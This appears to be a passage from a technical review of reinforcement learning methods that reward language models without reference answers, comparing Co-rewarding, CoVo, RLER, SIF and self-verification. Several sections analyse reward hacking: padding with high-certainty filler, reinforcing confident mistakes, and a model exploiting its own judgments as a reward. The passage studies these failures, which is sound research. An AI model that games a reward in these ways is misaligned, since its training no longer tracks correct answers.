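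Other methods change which answers a completion must match to earn a reward. Co-rewarding also samples answers to a reworded version of the question. In the formula He and colleagues give, a completion earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the reworded one. In the earlier group for 17 × 6, the answers were 102, 112, 112 and 92. If the reworded question gives 102, 102, 102 and 112, a completion that answers 102 or 112 earns one point, and one that answers 92 earns none.

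| Answer | Matches original vote | Matches reworded vote | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 112 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 112 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |

With ordinary voting, the correct completion had an advantage of −1. Here it has the same advantage as the wrong majority, so training no longer discourages it but doesn't favour it over 112 either. Rewording would not help if both versions of the question led to 112.

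CoVo scores the reasoning as well as the answer. It represents each completion as a vector whose length measures how consistent its intermediate steps are and whose angle measures how much they waver. It then averages the vectors of all completions with the same final answer. The reward is the length of that average plus a further term. Two vectors of length 1 average to length 1 if they point the same way and to 0.71 if they are at right angles. Because the reward uses an average rather than a count, a rare answer with steady reasoning can score higher than the most common one. The risk is that a model can reason steadily toward a wrong answer.

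### Combining two policies

When a policy's own votes determine its reward, training reinforces its confident mistakes. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted correctness rewards. With the total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. They also found that the errors from majority voting shift toward rewarding wrong answers during training.

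Their remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), trains two policies and pools their answers. Let $\bar{p}$ be the share of an answer, averaged over the policies. A completion's reward is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{p} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the answer has the largest share}]$$

where $\alpha$ is an estimate of how confident the two policies are in the leading answer. Suppose one policy answers 102, 112, 112 and 92 and the other answers 102, 102, 102 and 112. The pooled shares are 0.5 for 102, 0.375 for 112 and 0.125 for 92. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the correct answer earns 0.75, the answer 112 earns 0.19, and 92 earns 0.06. The second policy has corrected the first one's vote, and the minority answers keep some credit in case the vote is wrong.

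RLER also leaves some completions out of the update, depending on how much the policies agree. At the end it merges the two policies into one model. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems, with eight completions from each policy to match the other methods' total of 16. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition problems and the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right.

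| Training | One attempt (%) | At least one of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Majority voting | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| INTUITOR | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correctness reward | 38.9 | 55.5 |

RLER beat INTUITOR by 3.8 points and came within 1.4 points of the correctness reward. (The 6.2% and 3.6% in the abstract are relative differences.) But with eight attempts per problem, all four methods that train without answers did worse than the starting model, though RLER's drop was the smallest. These methods made single attempts more reliable but left unsolved some problems that the starting model could occasionally solve.

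Removing the second policy hurt accuracy more than removing any other component. Selecting completions seems less important. The selection is meant to filter out confident mistakes, but it kept almost as many completions when the pooled majority was wrong (11.3 of 16 on average) as when it was right (12.0).

The two policies probably still share many errors, since merging works best for models with the same starting point. The confidence estimate $\alpha$ also depends partly on a completion's average token probability, which padding can raise. This probably has little effect on length, because completions with the same answer earn the same reward. The main results cover accuracy and reward errors, so they don't show whether RLER changed length or repetitiveness.

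### Comparing more than the average confidence

Lu and colleagues keep self-certainty as the reward but stop averaging it over the whole completion. To test which tokens matter, they first sorted each completion's tokens by certainty and rewarded the average certainty of one band at a time. Rewarding the most certain tenth raised accuracy quickly, but accuracy later fell substantially. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain. This fits the earlier argument about padding, since filler mostly adds highly certain tokens.

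Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), compares completions of the same prompt in four steps:

1. It leaves out completions shorter than 550 tokens.
2. It sorts the remaining completions' tokens by self-certainty and takes ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly from the most certain to the least.
3. One completion beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
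4. A completion earns 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.

SIF also skips any prompt whose completions all earn the same reward. In a group of eight, a completion needs six wins out of seven to earn the reward, so at most three can earn it.

Lu and colleagues trained three models on the MATH problems for 115 steps and tested them on 12 benchmarks in mathematics and science. The table uses the final model for SIF but the saved model with the best validation accuracy for each of the other methods, which gives the other methods an advantage.

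| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen3-1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| INTUITOR | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| VIGOR | 21.6 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| TTRL | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Correctness reward | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

SIF beat INTUITOR and VIGOR on all three models, though TTRL beat it on Llama. On the Qwen models, SIF also beat the correctness reward. All methods shared one learning rate and schedule, which may not have suited the correctness reward, so the comparison with that reward needs repeating. VIGOR left the Llama model worse than before training. Wen and colleagues tested VIGOR on Qwen2.5 models, so its gains may not carry over to other families.

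The accuracy of training completions also fell less under SIF. Between the middle and the end of a run, it dropped from 75.2% to 71.1% under SIF, from 73.2% to 65.4% under VIGOR and from 68.6% to 24.6% under INTUITOR.

Limited evidence suggests that length and repetition grew more under INTUITOR than under SIF. From the best saved model to the last, the share of a completion taken up by its most frequent word rose from 9.1% to 11.5% under INTUITOR and from 9.4% to 10.1% under SIF. The paper gives token counts for one example problem, about the proper divisors of 284. SIF's solution grew from 1,870 to 2,093 tokens and stayed correct, while INTUITOR's grew from 2,691 to 3,641 tokens and became wrong. INTUITOR's longer solution calculates that 284 divided by 2 is 142, then repeatedly lists and checks the divisors without including 142. It also exceeds the 3,072-token limit used in training and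 in the paper's benchmark tests, so some of INTUITOR's lost accuracy may come from unfinished answers.

SIF does not remove the incentive to pad. Suppose a completion of 1,000 tokens gains 1,000 tokens of filler, all with higher self-certainty than the original text. The filler occupies the top half of the ranking. Because the windows are spread over the whole ranking, nine of them now cover more certain tokens than before, and only the last window, which holds the 100 least certain tokens, stays the same. The padded version beats the original by nine windows to none. Whether real filler has such high self-certainty remains an open question, as it was in earlier studies.

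The 550-token minimum probably helps protect against short-response collapse, because training cannot reinforce shorter completions. The minimum alone does not explain SIF's results. When Lu and colleagues added the minimum to INTUITOR in a separate comparison, final accuracy rose from 62.7% to 65.2%, while SIF reached 72.7%.

Their other tests make it hard to say which component matters most. In test-time training, replacing the ten windows with average self-certainty and dropping the minimum length lowered average accuracy after 40 steps only from 47.2% to 46.8%. With eight completions, this simpler method rewards the two with the highest average. Lu and colleagues also tried it in the longer MATH run, where accuracy peaked at 75.9% at step 20 and ended at 6.1%. The 40-step test was therefore probably too short to show what the windows contribute. Discarding completions at random did not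 prevent collapse either. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 15.1% even when training ignored 40% of them.

### Checks outside the policy

A reward that doesn't depend on the policy's confidence avoids these feedback loops. In the code experiments, GRPO with test-case rewards kept completions at 5,300–5,800 tokens with 8, 12 or 16 samples per problem, and entropy stayed high.

Some checks need no human-written answers. He et al. describe LADDER, which trains a model to find integrals and checks each result numerically at sample points. Absolute Zero has a model set its own programming tasks and runs code to obtain the correct outputs. In formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects each proof. In all three cases, solutions are hard to find but easy for a program to check.

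He et al. also tested whether a model can check its own solutions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, in which the player must reach a target number using each given number once. For example, 4, 6 and 25 can make 94 as 25 × 4 − 6. The model wrote a solution and then, in answer to a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. Both models became more accurate when the reward came from this judgment than when it was average log-probability.

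The agreement between the model's judgments and the true results dipped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%. He and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the model had stopped exploiting its own judgments and was learning to solve the puzzles. True accuracy kept rising, which supports this interpretation. The agreement figure is weaker evidence, because a judge that approved everything would also match the true results more than half the time once most solutions were right.

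They class self-verification as an external reward, but the judge is the model being trained, so its standards can change with every update. Self-verification also depends on the model's ability to follow instructions. Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, and the method worked with either of two judging prompts. With the base model, it worked only with the more detailed prompt, which told the model not to look for a new solution.

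Countdown is an unusually favourable case for self-judgment, since checking a solution takes only a line of arithmetic. Finding an error in a long solution can be about as hard as solving the problem. In the RLER experiments on competition mathematics, rewarding completions with a model's own judgments lowered average accuracy from 25.7% to 13.4%, the worst result of any method compared.

Programs that check answers are more reliable but cover fewer tasks, since code needs tests and a proof checker needs a formal statement of the problem. He et al. point to ordinary text as a broader source of rewards. RPT, for example, rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of an existing document. This works for any subject people have written about, but it doesn't check whether the model's solution to a new problem is right.
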